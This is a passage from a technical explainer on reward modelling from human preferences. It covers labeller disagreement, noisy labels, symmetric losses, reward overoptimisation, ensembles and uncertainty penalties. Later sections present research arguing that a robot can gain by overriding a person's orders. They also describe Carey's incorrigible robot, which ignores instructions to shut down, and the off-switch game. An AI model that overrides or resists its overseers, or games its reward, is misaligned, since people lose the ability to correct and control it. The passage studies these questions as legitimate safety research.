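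The thresholds clearly helped on MultiPref, where accuracy at eight billion parameters rose from 78.3 to 82.9 per cent. Part of this gain probably comes from the knowledge in Skywork, the scoring model. Skywork by itself scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, far above any of the one-billion-parameter models, and the experiment included no Bradley–Terry model trained on the same verdicts. RewardBench also counts one answer in each pair as correct, so it cannot test whether a wide spread corresponds to disagreement between people. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, all the one-billion-parameter models scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

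Numerical ratings are another way to give the spread a scale. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the model learns a mean and a spread for ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The spread is meant to reflect variation in human preferences. Lou and colleagues measure the reward model's own uncertainty separately, by how much three copies of the model differ, which is similar to the method Christiano and colleagues used.

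The best-scoring version draws a random score from the curve and penalises its squared distance from the rating. On average, this penalty equals the squared error of the mean plus the square of the spread, s². It is therefore smallest when the spread is zero, which makes the spread a poor measure of disagreement between labellers. A version that fitted the ratings' distribution directly scored slightly below a model with no spread, with 91.7 against 92.0 per cent on one base model and 87.6 against 88.3 on another.

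### A doubtful fact or a difference in values

Even if we measure the split perfectly, we still don't know what the policy should do. Suppose the students are choosing between two answers about whether they must apply for the grant again each year. They all want the correct answer, but they split 60 to 40 because they are unsure of the rules. If each student independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that A is correct are 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300 to 1. A policy trained at β = 0.05 has exactly those odds of writing A. These odds seem to exaggerate a 60 per cent preference, but they are the right degree of confidence that A is correct.

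With fewer votes the evidence is weaker, but the best policy is the same. Six votes out of ten give odds of 2.25 to 1. Always writing A is then right 69 per cent of the time, whereas writing it 60 per cent of the time is right only 54 per cent of the time. Everyone gains from backing the likelier answer. (The calculation fails if the labellers share a misconception, because their votes are then no longer independent.)

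Now suppose the students split because 60 want advice on essays and 40 need to know about grants. Always writing A still satisfies 60 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent for copying the split. But under that policy the same 40 students never get the answer they need, and no further evidence would show they were mistaken. At β = 0.1 they get it in 1.7 per cent of cases. Developers who sharpen a split over values are deciding whose interests count, and those who choose a small β for other reasons do so without noticing.

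They therefore need to know which kind of split they have. They can give labellers the missing facts and ask again, and they can also record which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per labeller, a population that is indifferent between two answers can look the same as one divided into two equal and opposed camps. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per labeller are enough to identify the types of labeller. The time labellers take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

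### Voting rules for policies

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers alternatives to the Borda count. One is the maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other assignment would win a majority against it on average. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to a whole policy, training it against copies of itself to produce answers that people would prefer to its opponent's. The method requires a model of pairwise preferences but not a single score for each answer.

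The case for Nash learning rests partly on a worst-case guarantee. Suppose people's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply their choices respond to a difference in reward. When η is large, the best achievable average reward can be about η times that of a policy trained on Bradley–Terry rewards without a KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues report that the worst-case factor for Nash learning is about η/2, and that no rule using one comparison per labeller can guarantee a smaller one.

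This protects the average, but a minority can still get its last choice every time. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the example with three answers, that is A, which 40 per cent of the students rank last. A rule that maximised the product of people's rewards would protect minorities better. It would choose an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half and 1 to the rest, although the averages are equal. But it requires data on how much each person gains, which single comparisons do not record.

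Another approach is to keep several reward models. Some of the researchers who wrote the survey had earlier fitted a small set whose combined votes reproduce the population's split on each pair. A system could then sample one of the models for each answer, which preserves variety over many uses and suits creative writing. But it leaves to chance whether the student who needs the grant gets the right advice. The system could also write a consensus statement or show several answers side by side, though this would mean more reading.

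### Personalising and asking

If the system gave each student their preferred answer, all 100 would be satisfied, compared with 60 under majority rule and 52 under random sampling. Fitting a separate reward model to every user would take far too many labels, so the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey describe each user as a mixture of a few shared reward functions and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices.

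The main objection to personalisation is that a system fitted to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and some researchers want limits on how far personalisation can go. It is also wrong for questions of fact, where a user's preference for a false answer is no reason to give it. Some disagreements also concern people outside the conversation. A personalised answer would serve someone who wants to cut down a stop sign, but not other drivers.

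Asking the user is simpler when one fact about them decides the matter. "Are you also looking for help with the costs?" would distinguish most students in one group from those in the other without estimating their preferences. Asking every time would become tiresome, so the system needs some sign that people in the user's position want different things, which a single reward does not provide. Users may also not know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might say she only wants help with her essay. A sentence about the grant in every answer would inform her and take the well-off students a few seconds to read.

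## Simulated labellers who make mistakes, and training pushed too far

Researchers can't count the wrong labels in a set of real comparisons, because there is no record of what each labeller would have chosen on reflection. With synthetic labels like those in the 2017 experiments, they know which output has the higher true reward, so they can corrupt any number of labels and measure how much true reward the trained policy still earns.

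*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a standard test for robot control. Its simulated labellers include one who is always right, one who picks the worse clip 10 per cent of the time, one who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and one who gives most weight to the end of each clip. Two leading methods of the time did fairly well with correct labels, but often badly when the labeller could choose the worse clip. In a walking task with a four-legged robot, labellers who skipped some pairs or called close ones equal were more useful than one who always named the correct winner.

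### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Suppose a share p of labellers prefer A to B, and a program then flips each label with probability f. The share of labels favouring A becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

so flipping 25 per cent of the labels halves every share's distance from one half. The last two columns of the table show how often a fully trained policy writes A at β = 0.1, if the reference policy writes both answers equally often.

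| True preference for A | Reward gap | Share after flips | Gap after flips | Policy, clean labels | Policy, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 50.5% | 0.02 | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 | 98.3% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The flips never move a share past 50 per cent, so enough data will still show the correct order of the answers, but limited data may not. If 60 per cent of labellers prefer A, the chance that fewer than 50 of 100 labels favour A is about 2 per cent without flips and 13 per cent with them. Because the flips halve the share's distance from 50 per cent, developers need about four times as many labels for a close pair to be as sure of the order as they would be without flips. If 40 per cent of labels are flipped, they need 25 times as many.

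The flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones, so no single change to β would restore the original policy. No share can exceed 75 per cent, so no gap can exceed 1.10. If the developers know the flip rate, they can build it into the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that 10 per cent of answers were random.

### The same number of errors, all in one direction

These flips are random errors. A systematic error recurs whenever the output has some particular feature. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers would choose the shorter sleep answer, B, if they read both answers carefully, but 25 of those 70 choose the longer answer, A, because it looks more thorough. A then gets 55 labels and B gets 45.

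Flipping 25 per cent of the labels at random would have left B ahead by 60 to 40. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, but random errors leave a reward gap of 0.41 in B's favour, while systematic errors produce a gap of 0.20 in A's favour. At β = 0.1, the policy writes A 1.7 per cent of the time with random errors and 88 per cent of the time with systematic errors. Collecting more labels makes the latter result more certain. The reward model may also learn to reward length in general, which would affect pairs that labellers judged correctly.

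In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random errors with several kinds that depend on the clips. They trained simulated robots with RIME, a method that discards or reverses labels that clash with the reward model's predictions. The table shows the average true reward over five runs for two of their three main tasks.

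| Task | Where the wrong labels fall | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | On similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| HalfCheetah | On small predicted gaps | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker | At random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | On similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker | On small predicted gaps | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

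When the predicted gap is small, a wrong label hardly clashes with the prediction, so RIME has little to detect. On HalfCheetah, errors of this kind lowered the return more than random errors at every rate, and with 40 per cent of labels wrong the robot hardly learned to run. On Walker they did no more harm than random errors at most rates, and errors on similar clips did much less harm at the two highest rates. Similar clips usually earn similar true rewards, so putting them in the wrong order does little harm, whereas random errors also reverse obvious comparisons.

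Li and colleagues found that when 10 per cent of labels were wrong, patterned errors led to lower returns than random ones in 83 per cent of the conditions on the three tasks. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the third task, Quadruped, for example, the average return with random errors was 575, with a standard deviation of 270.

They also compared RIME with three methods that have no mechanism for finding wrong labels. RIME came first in 6 per cent of conditions on HalfCheetah, 37 per cent on Walker and 44 per cent on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each come first 25 per cent of the time, so RIME was clearly weak only on HalfCheetah.

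The last experiment used vision-language models as labellers. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 46 per cent of pairs, mostly when the two images looked alike. The policy trained on its labels scored −201, better than the −2,237 for a policy trained with the same share of random errors. A larger model was wrong on 7 per cent of pairs, but its policy scored −158, worse than the −22 for random errors at that rate. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so this reversal may be due to chance. In a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal, none of the models gave labels good enough to train a successful policy.

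### Losses that cancel random flips

Some loss functions are designed to make random flips harmless. Write ℓ(g) for the loss on a label when the gap in favour of the chosen answer is g. If a share f of the labels is flipped, the average loss on a pair with a clear correct answer is

(1 − f) ℓ(g) + f ℓ(−g)

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals a constant, K, for every g. The average then becomes (1 − 2f) ℓ(g) + f K, which is the clean loss multiplied by one constant and increased by another. Any reward model that minimises the loss on clean labels therefore also minimises it when a fraction f of them are flipped, as long as f is below one half, and the developers don't need to know f. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is not symmetric, because a flipped label adds more and more loss as the gap grows.

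*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward was the digit's value. One symmetric loss, the sigmoid loss, is the probability the reward model gives to the opposite label. Another, the ramp loss, falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side. The table shows how often the trained reward model gave the larger digit the higher reward.

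| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (logistic) | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

With unlimited data, the logistic loss should also recover the order from randomly flipped labels. Its poor results here probably come from fitting individual wrong labels, since the networks made 100 passes over only 10,000 pairs.

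The benefit was smaller on language models, which were trained for a single pass over the data. Nishimori and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on two public preference datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, DPO won 79.6 per cent of these comparisons on one dataset and 55.5 per cent on the other, while the sigmoid loss won 82.1 and 60.7 per cent. Without flips, DPO won 84.5 and 60.3 per cent, and the sigmoid loss won 85.8 and 63.3 per cent.

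Symmetric losses preserve the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. If a share p of labellers prefers A, the average sigmoid loss is p − (2p − 1) σ(g), where g is now the gap in A's favour. For any p above one half, this loss keeps falling as g grows, so a 51 per cent preference pushes the gap towards infinity just as a 99 per cent preference does. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward than the reference policy, but the policy may still treat a nearly even split between labellers as a certain preference.

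Their guarantee covers errors that favour whichever answer comes first, but only if the error rate does not depend on what the answers contain. They acknowledge that in practice it often does, for instance because labellers confuse similar answers more often. In the sleep example, where labellers' attraction to length gave A 55 of 100 labels, a symmetric loss would make matters worse by pushing the gap between the answers' rewards towards infinity in the wrong direction.

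### How choosing by score selects for error

Even a reward model that is accurate on average will overrate some answers. Training and best-of-n sampling favour high-scoring answers, so they select overrated ones more often than random selection would.

Suppose that an answer's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and that both follow normal curves. Write v for the variance of the true reward and w for the variance of the error. If an answer scores s points above the average, its true reward exceeds the average by an expected

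s × v / (v + w)

A high score can come from a good answer, a favourable error or both, and each contributes in proportion to its variance. If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the best-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 3.5 above average, but its true reward is only 1.8 above average. A perfect scorer would have found an answer 2.5 above average.

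*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately when the error is small and bounded. Under these assumptions, the policy's expected true reward is lower than its score but always rises with the score.

Rare, very large errors can change this. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains an odd phrase that adds a huge amount to its score but has no effect on its true reward. The size of this bonus varies so widely that, if several sampled answers have one, the answer with the largest bonus wins. The true reward of the other answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly.

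| Answers sampled | Chance that none has the bonus | Average gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.0 |

The gain rises, then falls to zero, even though the reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000. If the phrase also made answers worse, heavy sampling would leave users worse off than choosing an answer at random would. Checking the reward model on a few hundred ordinary pairs would probably miss the problem. Statisticians call an error distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve.

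### Gao's gold reward model

Overoptimisation means training a policy past the point where its true reward starts to fall while its score from the reward model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. They used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and then optimised policies against these models. None of the labels was wrong by the gold model's standard, so any overoptimisation came from the limits of the smaller models and their data.

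The gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to it using the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. With a and b as fitted constants, the gold reward relative to the initial policy was

best-of-n sampling: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b determines how soon the errors outweigh it. Under the first curve, the gold reward peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

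Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

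Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the policy's gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, so the two methods need different divergence limits.

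Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than that it rises and then falls.

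### How far the labels can support the training

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation s. In the simplest case, where every answer could suit every prompt, a policy trained on M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most D can raise the average true reward by no more than

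s √(2 × the smaller of D and log(1 + 2M))

The limit on D exists because a policy close to the reference policy cannot concentrate on the few best answers. The limit on M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws. That is at most 4.9 standard deviations above the average with 100,000 comparisons, and 5.4 with a million. With 100,000 comparisons, a KL divergence above 12.2 (the logarithm of 200,001) cannot raise this maximum, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks overoptimisation.

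The tests of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The same form also fitted when the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model instead of always marking the better answer as preferred. That kind of random error averages out over repeated comparisons with different answers, but errors that depend on a feature of the answers would not, and the formula does not cover them.

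### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, which reduces the error if the models' errors differ. In the earlier case, where the error has the same variance as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real with one model. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the real share to 83 per cent. But if half of each model's error variance is shared with the others, the real share rises only to 63 per cent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67 per cent.

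*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in a setup like Gao's, with a gold reward model and, in one condition, 25 per cent label noise. It compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting from the average a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. Nearly every ensemble did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

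Using the lowest score in the ensemble, rather than the average, prevents one member's unusually high score from raising the result. This fails when all members overrate the same answer. Their scores may then hardly differ, so the penalty for spread is also small.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors, but also found that some errors differ between models. Training a policy against one reward model did not necessarily raise its score on another that had learned from the same labels. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the random seed for the final training on labels. Policies still learned to exploit some errors that every member shared, so Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating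 it.

### Doubt that more labels would remove

As in the 2017 experiments, a prediction of 50 per cent may mean that labellers are evenly split (aleatoric doubt) or that the model has too few relevant labels (epistemic doubt). Only epistemic doubt shrinks as labels accumulate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways to estimate it, including ensembles. It gives each answer a range of plausible rewards and counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. With a good method, correct predictions are often confident and wrong ones seldom are. The language model's size and prior training affected the results most, and starting from a model already tuned to score answers helped.

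Neither kind of doubt reveals a systematic error. If labellers' preference for longer answers gives the worse answer, A, 55 per cent of the labels, then 10,000 labels put the reward gap at 0.20 with a standard error of only 0.02. Little epistemic doubt remains, but the two answers are still ranked in the wrong order.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from deliberately flipping training labels. Its model fits a normal curve of possible rewards to each answer. The model's measured uncertainty rose as the share of flipped labels increased to 50 per cent, then fell beyond that point as the model became increasingly confident in the reversed order.

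### Penalising uncertain rewards

Sun, Cheng and colleagues subtract a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward during training. In their experiment, a second reward model, trained on the half of the labels that the first had not seen, provided the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. With the penalty, it kept rising until about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. But both reward models learned from the same labelling process, so any systematic error in the labels would count as true reward.

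The measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between an answer's curve and the curves of other answers. Two curves with the same mean and spread overlap completely and score 1. If their means are 4 apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, they score 0.14. An answer with an unusually high reward therefore counts as fairly certain just because it stands apart from the rest, and overoptimisation tends to produce such answers. However, the measure rose on unfamiliar material, from 0.031 on ordinary chat to between 0.046 and 0.065 on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese.

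### Discounting by labellers' variance

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also penalises disagreement between labellers. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the spread between several value estimates and the spread between three simulated labellers' ratings. In a small grid world where some squares give a misleading reward, it cut visits to those squares by 93.6 per cent, from about 4,290 to 274 over 100 episodes.

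This is weak evidence, because the labellers were programs and another set of results for the same size of grid gives 141 and 10 visits. The policy's average reward was also only 1.23, although reaching the goal gives 10, which suggests that it avoided the traps partly by achieving little. Division also has the drawback of favouring uncertain actions when values are negative, since dividing −10 by 2 gives −5.

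Discounting by disagreement also treats a difference in values as an error in the reward. If students disagree about whether an answer on the Pell Grant is useful, the method lowers that answer's reward for everyone, including those who need it. If all labellers make the same mistake, their ratings agree and the method applies no discount.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Developers can get a better opinion on uncertain answers instead of avoiding them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a large language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model can pick the better answer despite differences in style. A leading reward model did so 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The reasoning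 model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78.9 per cent of the time, but using it for every comparison would make training far too slow.

Xu and colleagues decide which pairs to send to the judge by calculating a factor u, which equals 1 for familiar material and grows with a pair's distance from the training data. They divide the predicted gap by u, so a gap of 2.20 with u = 2 becomes 1.10 and the prediction falls from 90 to 75 per cent. A pair goes to the judge if u exceeds a threshold. A small gap alone isn't enough, because labellers may be split, in which case a second opinion would add little. Choosing pairs by u raised accuracy more than sending the same number at random, and also produced better policies.

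The judge receives only pairs that look unfamiliar to the reward model. If the training data consistently favours longer responses, the reward model makes confident predictions on familiar pairs, so u stays low and the judge never checks them.

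## When a robot does better by not following an order

A labeller's own earlier choices, like a stronger judge, can sometimes give reason to overrule a doubtful label. If someone who has asked for the cheap train ticket five times then asks for the expensive one, the sixth request may be a slip. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out when a machine serves a person better by not doing what the person says. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The idea goes back at least to the "Do What I Mean" software of 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they had meant.

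### A person who knows the aim but orders it imperfectly

In the model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the robot can take one of several actions, and each action has measurable features, such as the price and travel time of a ticket. The reward for an action a is

reward(a) = θ · φ(a)

where φ(a) lists the features and θ lists the weight that the person gives to each. The person knows θ, the robot does not, and θ never changes. The person orders an action, and the robot then decides what to do. Both want the reward to be as high as possible.

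The person orders each action a with probability proportional to exp(reward(a) / τ), where τ is the amount of noise. When τ is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large, the orders are almost uniformly random. With only two actions, the person orders the better one with probability σ(g / τ), where g is the difference in reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model when τ = 1.

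Milli and colleagues compare an obedient robot, which carries out every order, with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes the best action under that estimate. They call the second robot's average extra reward over the obedient one its autonomy advantage. This advantage can be positive only if the second robot sometimes disobeys.

Suppose one ticket is worth 2 points more than the other, and the robot starts with even odds on which it is. At τ = 2, the person orders the better ticket 73 per cent of the time, and each order shifts the robot's log-odds by 1 towards the ticket ordered. If the person orders the cheap ticket five times and then the fast one once, the log-odds are 4, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the cheap ticket. Buying the cheap ticket anyway earns 1.9 points more on average than obeying the latest order.

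### Why the inferring robot does not lose on average

The first theorem concerns a robot that acts on its posterior mean, the average of all possible values of θ weighted by their probability given the orders. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward is its features multiplied by this average θ, so the robot takes the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of those available, so the robot's choice never has a lower expected reward than the order.

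The expectation comes from the robot's own beliefs. In the ticket example, the robot still buys the wrong ticket about once in 56 such cases. The theorem's guarantee holds only if the robot started with the right probabilities and the right model of how the person gives orders.

Milli and colleagues prove in their third theorem that this robot obeys every order if and only if the person never errs. If the person always orders the best action, the latest order is best under every θ that the robot still considers possible, and so also under their average. For the converse, the posterior mean approaches the true θ as orders accumulate, so the robot eventually takes the best action in every round. If it still never departs from an order, the orders must have been the best ones. Unlike an obedient robot, one that infers θ can do better than the person's orders, much as some trained models outperform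 their labellers.

### More to gain from a noisier person, but more slowly

In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions, each with 10 features. The researchers drew the features and the weights from a standard normal distribution and set τ to 2. The best of the 10 actions is then worth about 4.7 points more than an average one. A person choosing between those two would order the better one 91 per cent of the time. If the difference were only 1 point, the person would order the better one 62 per cent of the time.

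The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that made the past orders most probable, which takes less computation than the posterior mean. Developers also fit reward models by maximum likelihood. The robot earned more reward than the obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum possible for any robot, while it obeyed less and less until it followed only orders that were in fact best.

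The robot's eventual advantage was larger with a noisier person, but it took longer to reach. In the ticket example, the person orders the wrong ticket 27 per cent of the time at τ = 2 and 44 per cent at τ = 8, so a robot that knows the person's preference can correct more mistakes at τ = 8. But each order also carries less information at τ = 8, so the robot needs about 130 orders on average to become 55 to 1 sure of the preference, compared with 9 at τ = 2.

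The simulated people followed the assumed formula exactly, so these results confirm the reasoning but are no evidence about real people.

### From orders to labels

We can extend Milli and colleagues' argument to comparisons between answers, which they do not discuss, by treating a label as an order with two options. Suppose a labeller picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time, and answers A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. A label for A then gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that A is better. With no other evidence, the policy should follow the label despite the labeller's doubt, because A is still more likely to be the better answer.

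Suppose the label favours A by 1.5 to 1, but independent evidence from other labels favours B by 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives combined odds of 2.7 to 1 for B, or a probability of 73 per cent, so the policy should write B. It should override a label whenever the odds against it from other evidence exceed the label's own odds.

| Labeller is right | Odds for A from the label | Combined with 4 to 1 for B | Better choice |
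|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 for B | B |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | even | either |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.75 to 1 for A | A |

Stated confidence would therefore be useful here, provided that labellers are right more often when they say they are sure. It should take more outside evidence to overturn a well-founded judgement than a guess.

This rule assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. The posterior mean also accounts for how much better one response is than the other. Suppose A would be better by 1 point if the label is right, but B would be better by 3 if it is wrong, perhaps because B tells a user with a serious sleep disorder to see a clinician. If the label favours A and has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected value of writing A rather than B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points. The policy should then write B, even though the label is probably right.

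Ordinary reward models already override labels in this way. If one label contradicts those on many similar pairs, it barely changes the fitted difference in reward, so the trained policy follows the other labels.

### Pooling several labels

The simplest way to gather independent evidence is to ask more people and follow the majority. If each labeller is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among 25 is right about 85 per cent of the time.

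If every labeller makes the same mistakes, the gain disappears. More realistically, labellers share only some of their mistakes. For example, a common misconception might affect a quarter of the pairs, so that each labeller is right 30 per cent of the time on those pairs and 70 per cent of the time on the rest. A single label is still right 60 per cent of the time overall.

| Number of labels | Independent errors | Misconception on a quarter of pairs | Identical errors |
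|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 60% |

With the misconception, accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent. Pooling labels lowers accuracy on the affected pairs, from 30 per cent with a single labeller to less than 2 per cent with a majority vote of 25. With three labels, the second and third columns differ by less than a percentage point. A gain like the one Stiennon and colleagues measured with three labels is therefore weak evidence of what 25 would achieve.

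A majority vote also wastes information when some labellers are better than others. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of their answer. Labellers who are each right 60 per cent of the time give odds of 3.4 to 1 when three of them agree, and 5.1 to 1 when four do. The expert should therefore narrowly outweigh three of them but not four.

### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

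Milli and colleagues tested two kinds of mistake in the robot's model. The first is a wrong value of τ, which doesn't affect the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate. The orders depend only on θ / τ, so a wrong τ scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong τ can change what a robot does if it acts on its posterior mean, because τ determines how much the orders count relative to the robot's initial beliefs.

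For a reward model, this protection holds for best-of-n sampling but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards matters. It also applies only to random errors, since no value of τ describes a systematic error such as a bias towards long answers.

The second mistake is a wrong list of features. With extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, and its advantage still approached the maximum. With missing features, it obeyed less than it should have and could earn less reward than a robot that simply followed orders.

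Suppose that in the ticket example the cheap ticket is worth 2 points more on most days, but on one day in ten the person is late and the fast ticket is worth 10 points more. The person still orders with τ = 2. The table shows the points earned compared with always buying the wrong ticket, once the inferring robots have seen many orders.

| Robot | Ordinary day | Late day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
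| Follows every order | 1.46 | 9.93 | 2.31 |
| Infers, cannot tell when the person is late | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Infers, can tell when the person is late | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.80 |

A robot that has the missing fact scores half a point more than an obedient robot, and one that lacks it scores half a point less. The robot without the fact treats orders for a fast ticket as mistakes, although they are the most reliable orders the person gives. A reward model makes the same error if it overrides the judgement of a labeller who had a good reason that is missing from the model's inputs.

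A single order can suggest that the robot's model is missing a feature. Suppose three actions have feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so if the person orders it, either the order is a mistake or the person cares about something else too. Milli and colleagues build a test on this. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks, for each order, whether weights estimated from that order alone would lead it to the same action. With the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

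The test would not work on comparisons. As long as the two answers differ in at least one feature, some set of weights makes the chosen one better, so any single label would pass. Asking the same labeller about the pair again would be a better check, because it exposes many slips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes the original test and still fails. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of machines that learn from a person what to pursue.) The robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period the person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts every order correctly. Once it acts for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to stop.

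### Waiting for permission

A robot can propose an action and let the person decide, instead of choosing between obeying and disobeying. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has an action in mind but does not know what the action is worth to the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

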